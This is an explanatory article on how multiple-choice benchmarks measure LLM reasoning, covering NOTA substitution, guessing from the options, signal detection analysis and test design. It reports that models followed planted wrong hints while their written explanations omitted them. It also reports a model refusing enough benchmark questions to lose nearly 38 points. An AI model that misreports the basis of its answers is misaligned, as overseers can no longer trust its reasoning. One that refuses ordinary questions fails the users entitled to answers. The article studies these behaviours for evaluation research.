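When a model guessed the question from the four options and chose the right answer, its guess had the same meaning as the original 83 percent of the time on ARC and 77 percent on MMLU. When it chose wrongly, the figures were 9 percent and 13 percent. Guessing the question this way takes knowledge and inference, but it may also draw on memory, because both tests have been public for years. None of the guesses matched the original word for word, which is evidence against simple recitation, though a model that had partly memorized a question could still paraphrase it.

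A model's written reasoning may not be what caused its answer, so Balepur and colleagues checked it in several ways. GPT-5 could identify the option a model had picked from the reasoning alone in more than 90 percent of cases. The researchers also altered 42 sets of options, for example by replacing the right answer with "banana", and the models always either changed their answer or mentioned the oddity. These checks rule out the crudest mismatch between reasoning and answer. But a model could still pass them by choosing an option first and then writing a plausible defence of it, and the researchers treat the reasoning only as soft evidence.

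In one variation, the models could also choose "I don't know", which is arguably the honest reply when there is no question. The paper reports that accuracy consistently dropped by a few points, but its tables show that accuracy fell in 17 of 24 comparisons and rose in the other seven, with an average fall of 1.3 points. The prompt told the models to use any strategy, which presumably discouraged them from abstaining. With a more standard prompt, some models scored even lower, mainly because they declined to answer.

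### Elimination as reasoning

Raman and colleagues call models that use the options "test exploiters", but Balepur and colleagues object to treating this behaviour as a flaw by default. Students with partial knowledge also rule out options they know to be false, which requires the knowledge the test is meant to measure. For example, rejecting 22 as far too small for the numbers from 25 to 100 is a correct inference. Substituting each option into an equation is also a valid way to solve it, and a teacher who wanted to prevent this would leave out the options.

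Elimination works only if one of the options is right, though. On an ordinary test one of them is, and the solver is entitled to rely on that. Once NOTA is on the list, the other options may all be wrong, so ruling out 22 and 23 no longer shows that 75 is right. A good reasoner would notice this and check 75 directly. Whether models fail to notice, or notice and choose 75 anyway, is a separate question.

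How much this matters depends on what the test score is used for. A program that routes bank customers' messages to one of several departments chooses from a list, so skill at elimination is useful. But a patient who describes symptoms to a chatbot doesn't supply four diagnoses, one of them certain to be correct. For that use, a score earned with the options in view overstates what the model can do, even if every step of its reasoning was sound. The 20-to-30-point lead is therefore better read as a measure of how much the options help than as a measure of cheating.

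### What laboratories and independent testers still report

Multiple-choice tests are much less prominent in Anthropic's published results than they used to be. In its June 2026 system card for Claude Mythos 5, which describes the model's abilities and risks, Anthropic reported a score of 94.1 percent on GPQA Diamond, averaged over five runs. Anthropic also called the test saturated, meaning that scores are too close to the top to distinguish models, and said it planned to stop reporting the test for future models.

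A score of 94.1 percent means the model got about 12 of the 198 questions wrong. In Anthropic's standard set-up, the model thought at maximum effort and could see the options, as is usual for this test. This is one of the four conditions discussed here, and it uses the format in which Raman and colleagues found that large models gain most from the options.

Most of the other tests described alongside it don't use options. They ask for working code, mathematical proofs, exact final answers or research reports, which are harder to mark. For Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 very hard questions, Anthropic used an older Claude model as the marker. For proofs from the US mathematical olympiad, three models judged each proof, and the lowest mark counted. For one set of research tasks, the choice of judge can shift scores by 10 to 25 points, as much as many of the gaps between original and harder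 multiple-choice tests, without changing the order of the systems.

By November, the emphasis had moved further from exams. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) opens with software migrations, electronic devices the models designed, and a formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem completed in 30 hours.

Independent testers still used GPQA Diamond in 2026. *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems* describes results from the testing company Vals AI, in which Claude Fable 5 scored 93.18 percent with a second model, Claude Opus 4.8, answering the questions that Fable refused. If refusals count as wrong, the score is 55.56 percent. That difference of nearly 38 points is as large as the average gap in Tam and colleagues' NOTA experiment, but it comes from safety filters rather than from science or reasoning. Researchers also still use multiple-choice tests, and Eltahir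 and colleagues ran new models on GPQA and MMLU-Pro in September.

### Designing a better test

In the ICML version of their study, Raman and colleagues found that writing more convincing distractors, the obvious remedy, doesn't reliably stop models from using the options. Several other changes work better, though each has a drawback.

#### Ask first, show the options afterwards

The model reasons about the question alone, then sees the options and gives a letter. This keeps marking simple and prevents the model from working backwards from the options during its main reasoning. It takes little extra computation, because the second stage adds only a letter.

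The weak point is the step where the model matches its answer to a lettered option. After a correct free-response answer, DeepSeek-R1-70B chose the wrong letter 4 percent of the time, Llama-3-70B 9 percent and Qwen2.5 72B 40 percent. A low score may therefore reflect poor matching. Researchers can separate matching errors from wrong answers by recording the free-response answer as well as the letter.

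The second stage also has to be brief, which is a problem with current models. A model that reasons even when asked for only a letter, as GPT-6 Astra often did in *Turkish MMLU Pro*, can still test each option, so researchers should report how many tokens it used in the second stage.

#### Leave the options out where a program can check the answer

Free response is closer to how people use these models, and for calculations and formulas it's probably the best choice.

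Even there, marking needs care, as the trouble with 0.33 and 0.333 shows. A tolerance of, say, 1 percent would fix that example but might accept a wrong answer elsewhere. If a question has no short exact answer, a person or another model has to judge the response, which is slower or less certain. Dropping those questions shifts the test towards mathematics, where CoT helps most, so a smaller gap might only reflect the new mix of questions. Raman and colleagues' phrase filter for MMLU doesn't seem to have removed reasoning-heavy subjects more than others, but requiring answers that a program can check is a stricter condition.

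#### Run the options alone as a check on the questions

If several models can pick the correct answer without seeing the question, someone should look at why. Balepur and colleagues give the example of a question about the best way to demonstrate an exothermic reaction, one that gives off heat. The options were a car engine, a refrigerator, a frying pan and a glass bottle. Gemini 2.5 Pro picked the engine without seeing the question, because it was the only option not found in a kitchen. When the researchers replaced the engine with a gas stove, the model picked the glass bottle.

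This check is easy to run, but a high score doesn't prove that a question is flawed, since the model may have worked out what the question was. People have to read the model's reasoning to tell whether it did. Balepur and colleagues repaired one question to illustrate the method but didn't measure how well it works across a whole test.

#### Score the NOTA-keyed questions separately

An average over all the questions hides how a model handles a missing answer, as it did in WiCkeD. Test results should include accuracy on questions where "none of the above" (NOTA) is the correct answer, accuracy on the rest, and how often the model chose NOTA wrongly. They should also include the share of questions where NOTA is correct, because precision is hard to interpret without it.

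Splitting a small test makes the accuracy measured on each part less certain. If NOTA replaces a random option on GPQA Diamond, only about 50 questions lose their correct answer. At 50 percent accuracy, the margin of error on those questions would be about 14 points either way. Running every question twice, once with NOTA replacing the correct answer and once with it replacing a wrong one, gives 198 questions of each kind and a much narrower margin, but takes twice the computation. Experts also need to confirm that NOTA is correct on each altered question, which is likely to be the largest expense in subjects other than mathematics.

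#### Publish all four cells

If a laboratory reports only accuracy on the original test with reasoning, readers can't calculate the gap or the share of it that CoT closes. Cocchieri, Ragazzi and colleagues (2026) make a similar complaint about medical tests in *ReMedQA*, calling a single accuracy score a poor proxy for competence. Publishing all four accuracies would fix this but require about four times as many runs. On MMLU-Pro, that means roughly 48,000 answers instead of 12,000, though the direct answers are short and take little compute.

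The direct cells are the hardest to get right for models that can't fully switch off their reasoning, and "lowest available effort" would be a more accurate label for those cells than "direct". Each cell also needs a count of refusals and unreadable answers, given how much refusals alone changed Claude Fable 5's score. Publishing the answer to each question would let others calculate paired margins of error and find copying mistakes like those in the WiCkeD tables. But published answers can end up in later models' training data, so a test's owner may prefer to number the questions, withhold their text, and release only whether each answer was right.

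## Does the remaining gap show a failure of reasoning?

Models that write out their steps still lose accuracy when "none of the above" (NOTA) replaces the right answer, and some researchers conclude that the models weren't reasoning. Bedi and colleagues, who put this most plainly, argue that the change shouldn't affect a model's accuracy if it reasons through a medical question, and that a fall "would suggest reliance on pattern matching rather than reasoning". Their argument depends on four premises.

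1. The model knew the answer to the original question.
2. The altered question requires the same knowledge.
3. What the alteration adds is a demand for reasoning.
4. Chain-of-thought (CoT) prompting gave the model a real chance to reason.

If all four are true, the remaining errors are failures of reasoning. It's easy to check that the model had the knowledge to answer and that no other option is defensible for simple sums, but both are doubtful for medicine or ethics. It's doubtful almost everywhere that the alteration tests reasoning, because a model can work out that the answer is missing and still not indicate this in its response.

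### Whether the model knew the original answer

A model can get the original question right by luck or by ruling out options, and on some tests it can often answer correctly without seeing the question. Raman and colleagues gave models only the answer options from PIQA, a two-option test of physical common sense. All but one of the reasoning models picked the right option more than 80 percent of the time.

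Lucky answers disappear when NOTA replaces the right option, so they widen the gap. Suppose a model that doesn't know an answer guesses evenly among the m options it can't rule out, and never guesses NOTA. For every lucky guess it makes m − 1 wrong ones, so

lucky answers = wrong answers on the original test ÷ (m − 1)

The table applies this to three of the models Bedi and colleagues tested and to the 28-model average from Tam and colleagues. All figures are percentages of the questions.

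| | Wrong on original | Lucky, guessing among four | Lucky, guessing between two | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 7.4 | 2.5 | 7.4 | 8.8 |
| o3-mini | 4.4 | 1.5 | 4.4 | 16.2 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 19.1 | 6.4 | 19.1 | 38.2 |
| Average of 28 models | 26.2 | 8.7 | 26.2 | 38.8 |

If models can usually narrow the choice to two answers, luck could account for most of DeepSeek-R1's gap and half of Llama's, but only about a quarter of o3-mini's. These are upper limits, since some wrong answers come from firm misconceptions rather than guesses.

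Defenders of the argument can reply that researchers should reduce the role of luck by keeping only the questions a model answers reliably. *LLMs May Perform MCQA by Selecting the Least Incorrect Option* did roughly that, and most of the models it tested still usually failed to choose "none of the above" when it was correct, so luck explains part of the gap but not all of it.

A different problem is that some questions require only recall. Nwadike and colleagues define memorization as reproducing a known piece of text almost exactly, and reasoning as a search through intermediate steps, where each step depends on the result of the previous one. One of their examples of memorization is an MMLU question on the name of the fallacy of treating a lack of evidence as proof. Nobody could derive the answer, "appeal to ignorance", from the question alone. A model that recalls the term knows the answer,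 so the premise holds. But because the original question required no reasoning, a lower score on the altered version can't show that the model's reasoning has failed.

### Whether the altered question needs the same knowledge

The other options in the fallacy question are "double negative", "equivocation" and "burden of proof". Without "appeal to ignorance", "burden of proof" becomes tempting and arguably defensible, because someone who treats a lack of evidence as proof is shifting the burden of proof to the other side. A solver of the original question only had to know which label fitted better, but now has to know whether "burden of proof" fits well enough. That depends on a finer point about how logicians use the term, which a solver who doesn't know it can't learn by reasoning more.

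In the medical study, the clinician rejected 32 of the 100 altered questions, which gives a rough idea of how much this matters. Suppose a perfect doctor took the test with those 32 questions left in and chose a defensible remaining option on each. The doctor would score 100 percent on the originals and 68 percent on the altered versions, a gap of 32 points, despite making no reasoning errors. Because the sample had only 100 questions, the true share of faulty questions could be from about 24 to 42 percent.

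General tests probably have fewer faulty questions than medical ones. *None of the Others* replaced the right answer on nearly every MMLU question, and the models it tested lost an average of 36 points. Human labelers in the WiCkeD study classified 17 percent of MMLU questions as single-best-answer, while the stricter rules of Tam and colleagues exclude about 40 percent of the questions in a typical subject. If the models were as accurate on those questions as on the rest, faulty questions could account for between 11 and 26 of the 36 points. The upper figure is probably too high, because a question can break the stricter rules without having a defensible second answer.

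The best reply is that Bedi and colleagues removed the faulty questions and every model still lost accuracy. Only one clinician checked the questions, so a few faulty ones may remain. Those could explain DeepSeek-R1's net loss of six questions, but not Llama's loss of 26.

Even a fair altered question may be harder than the original. *Multiple-choice test items with "none of the above" as an alternative* analyses idealized tests mathematically and finds that questions are harder with this option than without it, whether the scoring encourages or discourages guessing. Some gap is therefore normal for any test-taker with incomplete knowledge.

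### Noticing that the answer is missing, and saying so

Psychologists use signal detection theory to separate how well someone can detect something from how readily they report it. The same method works for a model that has to detect a missing answer.

Suppose the model assigns each question an internal score for how likely it is that the answer is missing. When the answer is listed, these scores follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. When it is missing, the same curve is shifted up by d′, the sensitivity. The model chooses NOTA when the score exceeds a threshold c, the criterion, measured from the midpoint between the two curves. A positive c means that the model is biased towards the listed options.

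Two rates are enough to estimate both numbers. The hit rate H is how often the model chooses NOTA when NOTA is right, and the false-alarm rate F is how often it chooses NOTA when another option is right. If z converts a proportion into a position on the bell curve, then

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −[z(H) + z(F)] ÷ 2

In the experiment by Raman and colleagues, DeepSeek-R1-70B had a hit rate of 58 percent and a false-alarm rate of 6 percent. The z values are 0.20 and −1.55, which give a sensitivity of about 1.76 and a criterion of about 0.68. With the same sensitivity and a neutral criterion of zero, its hit rate would be about 81 percent and its false-alarm rate about 19 percent. It would then score about 81 percent instead of 58 on a test where NOTA is always right, without getting any better at detecting a missing answer.

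The model's reluctance isn't necessarily a mistake. If NOTA is right on a share q of the questions, the criterion that gives the fewest errors is

best c = ln[(1 − q) ÷ q] ÷ d′

Raman and colleagues designed their four-option tests so that NOTA was right a quarter of the time. The best criterion is then ln 3 ÷ 1.76, or 0.62, very close to the model's 0.68. At that rate, the model would make errors on 15 percent of the questions with its actual criterion and on 19 percent with a neutral one. But the published figures imply that NOTA was right on about 38 percent of the questions counted, which would put the best criterion at 0.28. The model would then be somewhat too reluctant to choose NOTA, but using the best criterion would only cut its errors from about 20 percent to 18 percent.

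Reluctance to choose NOTA that would suit a mixed test looks like a serious failure when NOTA is always the answer. A model that sees each question separately can't learn the pattern as the test goes on, and its training gives it little reason to expect NOTA. Tam and colleagues found the option in only 352 of MMLU's 14,042 test questions.

The same calculation separates the other models more clearly than their raw rates do.

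| Model | Sensitivity | Criterion | Hits with a neutral criterion |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-70B | 1.76 | 0.68 | 81% |
| Llama-3-70B | 1.18 | 0.69 | 72% |
| DeepSeek-R1-7B | 1.02 | 0.66 | 70% |
| Mistral 7B | 0.34 | 0.64 | 57% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 0.13 | 0.11 | 53% |
| QwQ-32B | −0.03 | 0.35 | 49% |

The first four models are almost equally reluctant to choose NOTA, so they differ mainly in how well they detect that the answer is missing. This supports the defenders, since a difference in sensitivity can reflect a difference in reasoning. But it can also come from knowledge or from trouble with the format, which may explain the last two rows. The comparison is also rough, because reasoning models reason again when the options appear while ordinary models may not, and because one pair of rates can't confirm that the two bell curves have the same width.

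How often a model chooses NOTA also depends on the task. Raman and colleagues showed models only the options, without the question. NOTA was correct a quarter of the time, but reasoning models chose it 56 percent of the time and ordinary models 30 percent. In their written steps, the reasoning models more often treated the problem as a trick question.

Defenders can object that choosing an option after finding it wrong is bad reasoning, however rarely NOTA is the correct answer. This objection is right for arithmetic. If a model works out that 59 + 63 is 122, and the options are 117, 123 and NOTA, then 123 is wrong regardless of how tests usually work. But when a model is unsure of a diagnosis, it can reasonably consider how often NOTA is correct.

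### Sums with no right option

Góral, Wiśnios and colleagues (2024), in *Wait, that's not an option*, used sums of this kind. They gave models two wrong options, without "none of the above", and the instruction "Respond solely with A or B". A model got credit if it pointed out that neither option was right or gave the correct answer anyway. The researchers also used 400 MMLU questions and 200 medical exam questions.

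Each question came in three versions: one with a warning that the answer might not be among the options, one with nothing added, and one with an instruction that the model must choose exactly one option. In a control condition, one of the two options was right. The table gives the percentages for the sums.

| Model | Control | No warning | Warning | Told to choose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 100 | 0.1 | 99 | 0 |
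| GPT-4o | 100 | 0 | 0.9 | 0 |
| o1-mini | 100 | 41.8 | 39 | 18.2 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 100 | 64.5 | 97.3 | 57.3 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 94.5 | 42.5 | 100 | 91.5 |
| Qwen2-Math-7B, base | 100 | 99 | 100 | 95.5 |
| Qwen2-Math-7B, aligned | 89.1 | 16 | 53 | 16 |
| DeepSeekMath-7B, base | 100 | 92 | 99 | 94.5 |
| DeepSeekMath-7B, instruction-tuned | 86.4 | 12 | 30 | 42.5 |
| DeepSeekMath-7B, aligned | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |

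("Aligned" models have had further training on human preferences.)

Claude 3.5 Sonnet is the clearest case. The warning contains no arithmetic, but adding it took the model from almost never objecting to almost always objecting. The model could already work out that both sums were wrong, but without the warning it rarely said so because the prompt had told it to reply with one letter.

Only large differences in this table are trustworthy, because the scores seem to come from different sets of sums. The 55 single-digit sums, each asked in two orders, give 110 answers, and a set of 100 larger sums gives 200. Some scores are possible only with 110 answers and others only with 200, even within one model's row. Claude's 0.1 percent isn't possible with either and may be a misprint for 10. *When All Options Are Wrong*, an earlier version of the study by Góral and Wiśnios, reported that Llama 3.1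 70B objected 13 percent of the time without a warning, but the later version reports 60 percent.

The base models did much better than their instruction-tuned versions, and Góral and colleagues suggest that training models to be helpful can weaken their critical judgement. A simpler explanation is that base models haven't learned to obey the instruction "Respond solely with A or B". In a published example, the base Qwen2-Math works out the sum, notes that it isn't listed, and then invents more questions. But further training on human preferences raised DeepSeekMath's score from 12 to 100 percent, so such training doesn't always weaken a model's judgement. In both cases, training changed the models' tendency to object far more than their ability to add.

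Two further tests make weak arithmetic an even less likely cause. When the researchers replaced the options with nouns such as "piano" and "jellyfish", GPT-4o mini and Claude 3 Haiku still chose one every time. GPT-4o almost never objected to wrong sums, but when both options were unsafe or plainly wrong advice, such as two bad ways to use bleach, it rejected both 88 percent of the time without being warned. GPT-4o can therefore reject every option when its training leads it to.

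Góral and colleagues report that CoT prompting brought improvements of more than 85 percent, but it didn't always help. When asked for 59 + 63, Claude 3 Haiku reached 122 in its written steps and then concluded, "Therefore, the answer is B. 123". That conclusion doesn't follow from the earlier steps, so the defenders can fairly call it a failure of reasoning. But the failure is very narrow, and a model that was simply following the instruction to answer A or B would have written much the same thing.

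### People lose accuracy too

Students also do worse when "none of the above" (NOTA) is the right answer. Tam and colleagues cite a 2014 experiment by DiBattista, Sinnige-Egger and Fortuna in which average scores fell from 61.4 to 41.8 percent. Klapproth, in *Which role play distractors in multiple-choice items*, gave 128 students one of three versions of a test, in which NOTA was the right answer, a wrong answer or absent. NOTA made the test harder but didn't significantly change its reliability or how well it separated strong students from weak ones.

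In *Does Using None-of-the-Above (NOTA) Hurt Students’ Confidence?*, Little (2023) ran four experiments testing how a NOTA option affects students' confidence and performance, using trivia questions online and course material in the classroom. Little notes that students say questions with this option can be tricky, and that assessment researchers consider it a problem. Tam and colleagues mention a parallel in police line-ups, where witnesses tend to pick someone even when the culprit isn't there.

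*Manipulations of choice familiarity in multiple choice testing* (2014) asked participants how confident they were and found signs that some recalled the right answer first and then used it to reject the options. A good solver should do the same, as when it works out 76 and sees that 76 isn't on the list.

Góral and colleagues gave 50 people 30 sums, including three trick sums with no right option. Participants typed their answers, so they could object. They averaged 26.5 right on the 27 ordinary sums, but 14 people didn't object to any of the trick sums. The reported average of 2.02 trick sums spotted can't be correct, because the paper also reports that 14 people spotted none and 15 spotted two. Even if everyone else spotted all three, the average would be at most 1.86. People therefore missed at least 38 percent of the trick sums.

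Nobody would conclude that these people can't add. If a fall in accuracy shows that models aren't reasoning, it should show the same about students, and few teachers would accept that. The argument therefore fails without further evidence about models.

The size of the models' loss might be evidence of a failure of reasoning. The students in the 2014 experiment lost 19.6 points and the 28 models lost 38.8, about twice as much in both points and log-odds. But the students and the models answered different questions, and some of the models' questions were faulty. Even similar losses could have different causes. A student may be in a hurry or assume that the teacher made a typing error, while a model may be following a habit from its training. The human results show that a test-taker who can reason may still do badly on these questions, but they don't show that the models are reasoning.

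### Whether the written steps produce the answer

The argument also assumes that a model prompted to write out its steps uses them to reach its answer. Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues (2026), in *Faithful or Just Plausible?*, tested this on 100 MedQA questions with ChatGPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Each model wrote up to five steps, and each step had to quote a few words from the question as evidence. The researchers then blanked out one quotation at a time in the question and asked it again. This removed the evidence the steps had cited, although the researchers describe it as removing reasoning steps.

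| Model | Right at first | Right answers spoiled | Wrong answers fixed | Right after blanking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-5 | 92% | 5% | 31% | 90% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 86% | 11% | 14% | 78% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 89% | 9% | 22% | 84% |

Only 10 to 12 percent of the removals changed the answer. Afolabi and colleagues conclude that the steps often didn't drive the answers, and that removing them helped more often than it harmed. The second claim confuses rates with numbers. ChatGPT-5 had 92 right answers to spoil and only 8 wrong ones to fix, so blanking cost it the equivalent of 4.6 questions and gained it 2.5. Accuracy fell for all three models. (The paper's text has a fall of 1 point for Claude, but the rates in the table imply about 8.)

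The first claim is also doubtful, because medical questions often contain more clues than a solver needs. One of the published examples describes a baby with repeated bacterial infections, pale skin, silver hair and unusual white blood cells. If you blank out "recurrent bacterial infections", the next sentence still mentions several hospital stays for bacterial infections. A careful doctor would give the same diagnosis, so an unchanged answer isn't evidence against the reasoning.

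In a second, more damaging experiment in the study, the researchers added a line such as "Hint: the correct answer is B", where B was wrong. The models chose the hinted option 74 to 85 percent of the time, and their accuracy fell from around 90 percent to between 13 and 26 percent. ChatGPT-5 and Gemini never mentioned the hint in their explanations. Claude mentioned it about half the time, and was as likely to follow it when it did as when it didn't. The explanations were only two to four sentences long, so they may leave out much of the models' reasoning, but they often left out the main reason for the answer.

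Reasoning models seem to mention such influences more often. *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?* (2025) tested seven kinds of misleading cue and examined the answers that changed because of them. In those answers, DeepSeek-R1 mentioned one kind of cue 59 percent of the time and the other six between 0 and 34 percent of the time. DeepSeek's ordinary chat model hardly ever mentioned any of them.

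Nwadike and colleagues accept that written steps can be misleading, but think critics overstate this. Citing work by Zaman and Srivastava, they argue that many tests require a model to list everything that influenced it. An influence the model doesn't mention can still affect the answer through the written steps, and the steps can matter without being a complete account.

Written steps clearly help with calculation. Llama 3.1 8B did about four times as well on grade-school problems when it worked through a plan in writing as when it answered at once. But the steps may do very little for a diagnosis that a model recognizes immediately, so a wrong answer after them isn't good evidence that the model tried to reason and failed. The model may have had the chance to reason and not taken it, but that would show only that it didn't reason on that occasion, which is a weaker claim than that it can't.

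### Four explanations of the gap

The doubts about the premises point to other explanations of the remaining gap, and each predicts something different.

| Explanation | Prediction | Result that fits | Result that doesn't |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recall in place of reasoning | Bigger losses on public questions than on private or translated ones | Models lost 36 points on MMLU and 32 on a private exam | Losses were the same in translation |
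| Weak checking of options | Small losses where the model can calculate, bigger ones where wrong options are close | o3-mini lost almost nothing in mathematics and a great deal in literature | Some models chose a noun as the answer to a sum |
| Answer habit | Warnings or practice with NOTA shrink the loss without adding knowledge | A warning raised Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score on sums from almost nothing to 99 percent | Models with the same criterion differ in sensitivity |
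| Faulty questions | Losses shrink after expert review, and CoT doesn't help with the faulty part | 32 of 100 medical questions failed review | All six models still lost accuracy on the other 68 |

Recall is the explanation for the gap with the least support, since memorizing an answer makes it easier to notice when that answer is missing from the options. Faulty questions certainly add to the gap in medicine and the humanities, but they can't explain lower scores on arithmetic questions.

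The answer-habit explanation has the strongest experimental support, because researchers have changed the habit directly and seen the loss shrink, as Tam and colleagues did by training a model on NOTA questions. Signal detection theory shows how a fixed reluctance to choose NOTA, applied in every subject, can still cause a much smaller loss in mathematics. In an invented example, a model has a criterion of 0.68, like DeepSeek-R1-70B's, in both mathematics and literature. Its sensitivity is 4 in mathematics, where a calculated answer is either on the list or not, and 1 in literature.

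| | Misses NOTA, neutral criterion | Misses NOTA, criterion of 0.68 | Extra misses from reluctance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 2% | 9% | 7 points |
| Literature | 31% | 57% | 26 points |

The same reluctance hurts performance nearly four times as much in literature, because the evidence that the answer is missing is weaker there. Weak checking and answer habit therefore make each other worse. Of the four explanations, only weak checking is clearly a failure of reasoning, and even that can come from a lack of knowledge.

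An experiment could separate weak checking from answer habit by measuring hits and false alarms in each subject, with and without CoT. This would show whether CoT raises a model's sensitivity or only moves its criterion.

### Judging the steps as well as the answer

In their May 2026 paper, Nwadike and colleagues propose evaluating a model's written reasoning as well as its final answer, scoring the steps for faithfulness and validity. Steps are faithful if they reflect the information the model actually used, and valid if each one is correct and they are consistent with each other and with the conclusion. A model may faithfully report an invalid argument, or write a valid one that had no effect on its answer.

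To test faithfulness, a researcher changes a step that ought to matter and checks whether the answer changes too. In the question about how many whole numbers there are from 25 to 100, suppose that NOTA has replaced 76 and the model's working reads "100 minus 25 is 75, add one, 76". Deleting "add one" and the 76 leaves 75, which is on the list, so a model that relies on its working should switch from NOTA to 75. The changed working has to lead to a different option. Changing "add one" to "add two" gives 77, which isn't on the list either, so NOTA would still be the right choice whether or not the model used its working.

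Validity is easier to check in some subjects than in others. A program can verify arithmetic or a formal proof, and can rerun the searches and other tools that a model used. OpenAI's PRM800K already provides a large set of math solutions with a human verdict on each step. Where no such check exists, Nwadike and colleagues would let a judge mark the steps against written criteria, but they treat the result as weaker evidence.

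This kind of marking would have shown that Claude 3 Haiku's addition was valid and that the error was in its conclusion. An accuracy score groups that answer with those from models that added the numbers wrongly or didn't add them at all.

*Medical reasoning in LLMs* tested DeepSeek-R1 on 100 MedQA questions, and the model got 93 right. The researchers broke its reasoning on the other seven into separate decisions about diagnosis and treatment, and a clinician compared these with good medical practice. Reading only the wrong answers misses right answers that came from bad reasoning, which are the most likely to turn wrong when the options change.

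The same review would suit the NOTA experiments. With CoT prompts, the six models in the study by Bedi and colleagues gave 153 wrong answers in total to the 68 NOTA-keyed questions. A clinician could read the written steps for each wrong answer and record whether the model reached the original answer and then chose something else, got the medicine wrong, only compared the options, or made a fair case for the option it chose. Bedi and colleagues published only the totals, so nobody outside the study can tell how many of the 153 were failures of reasoning.
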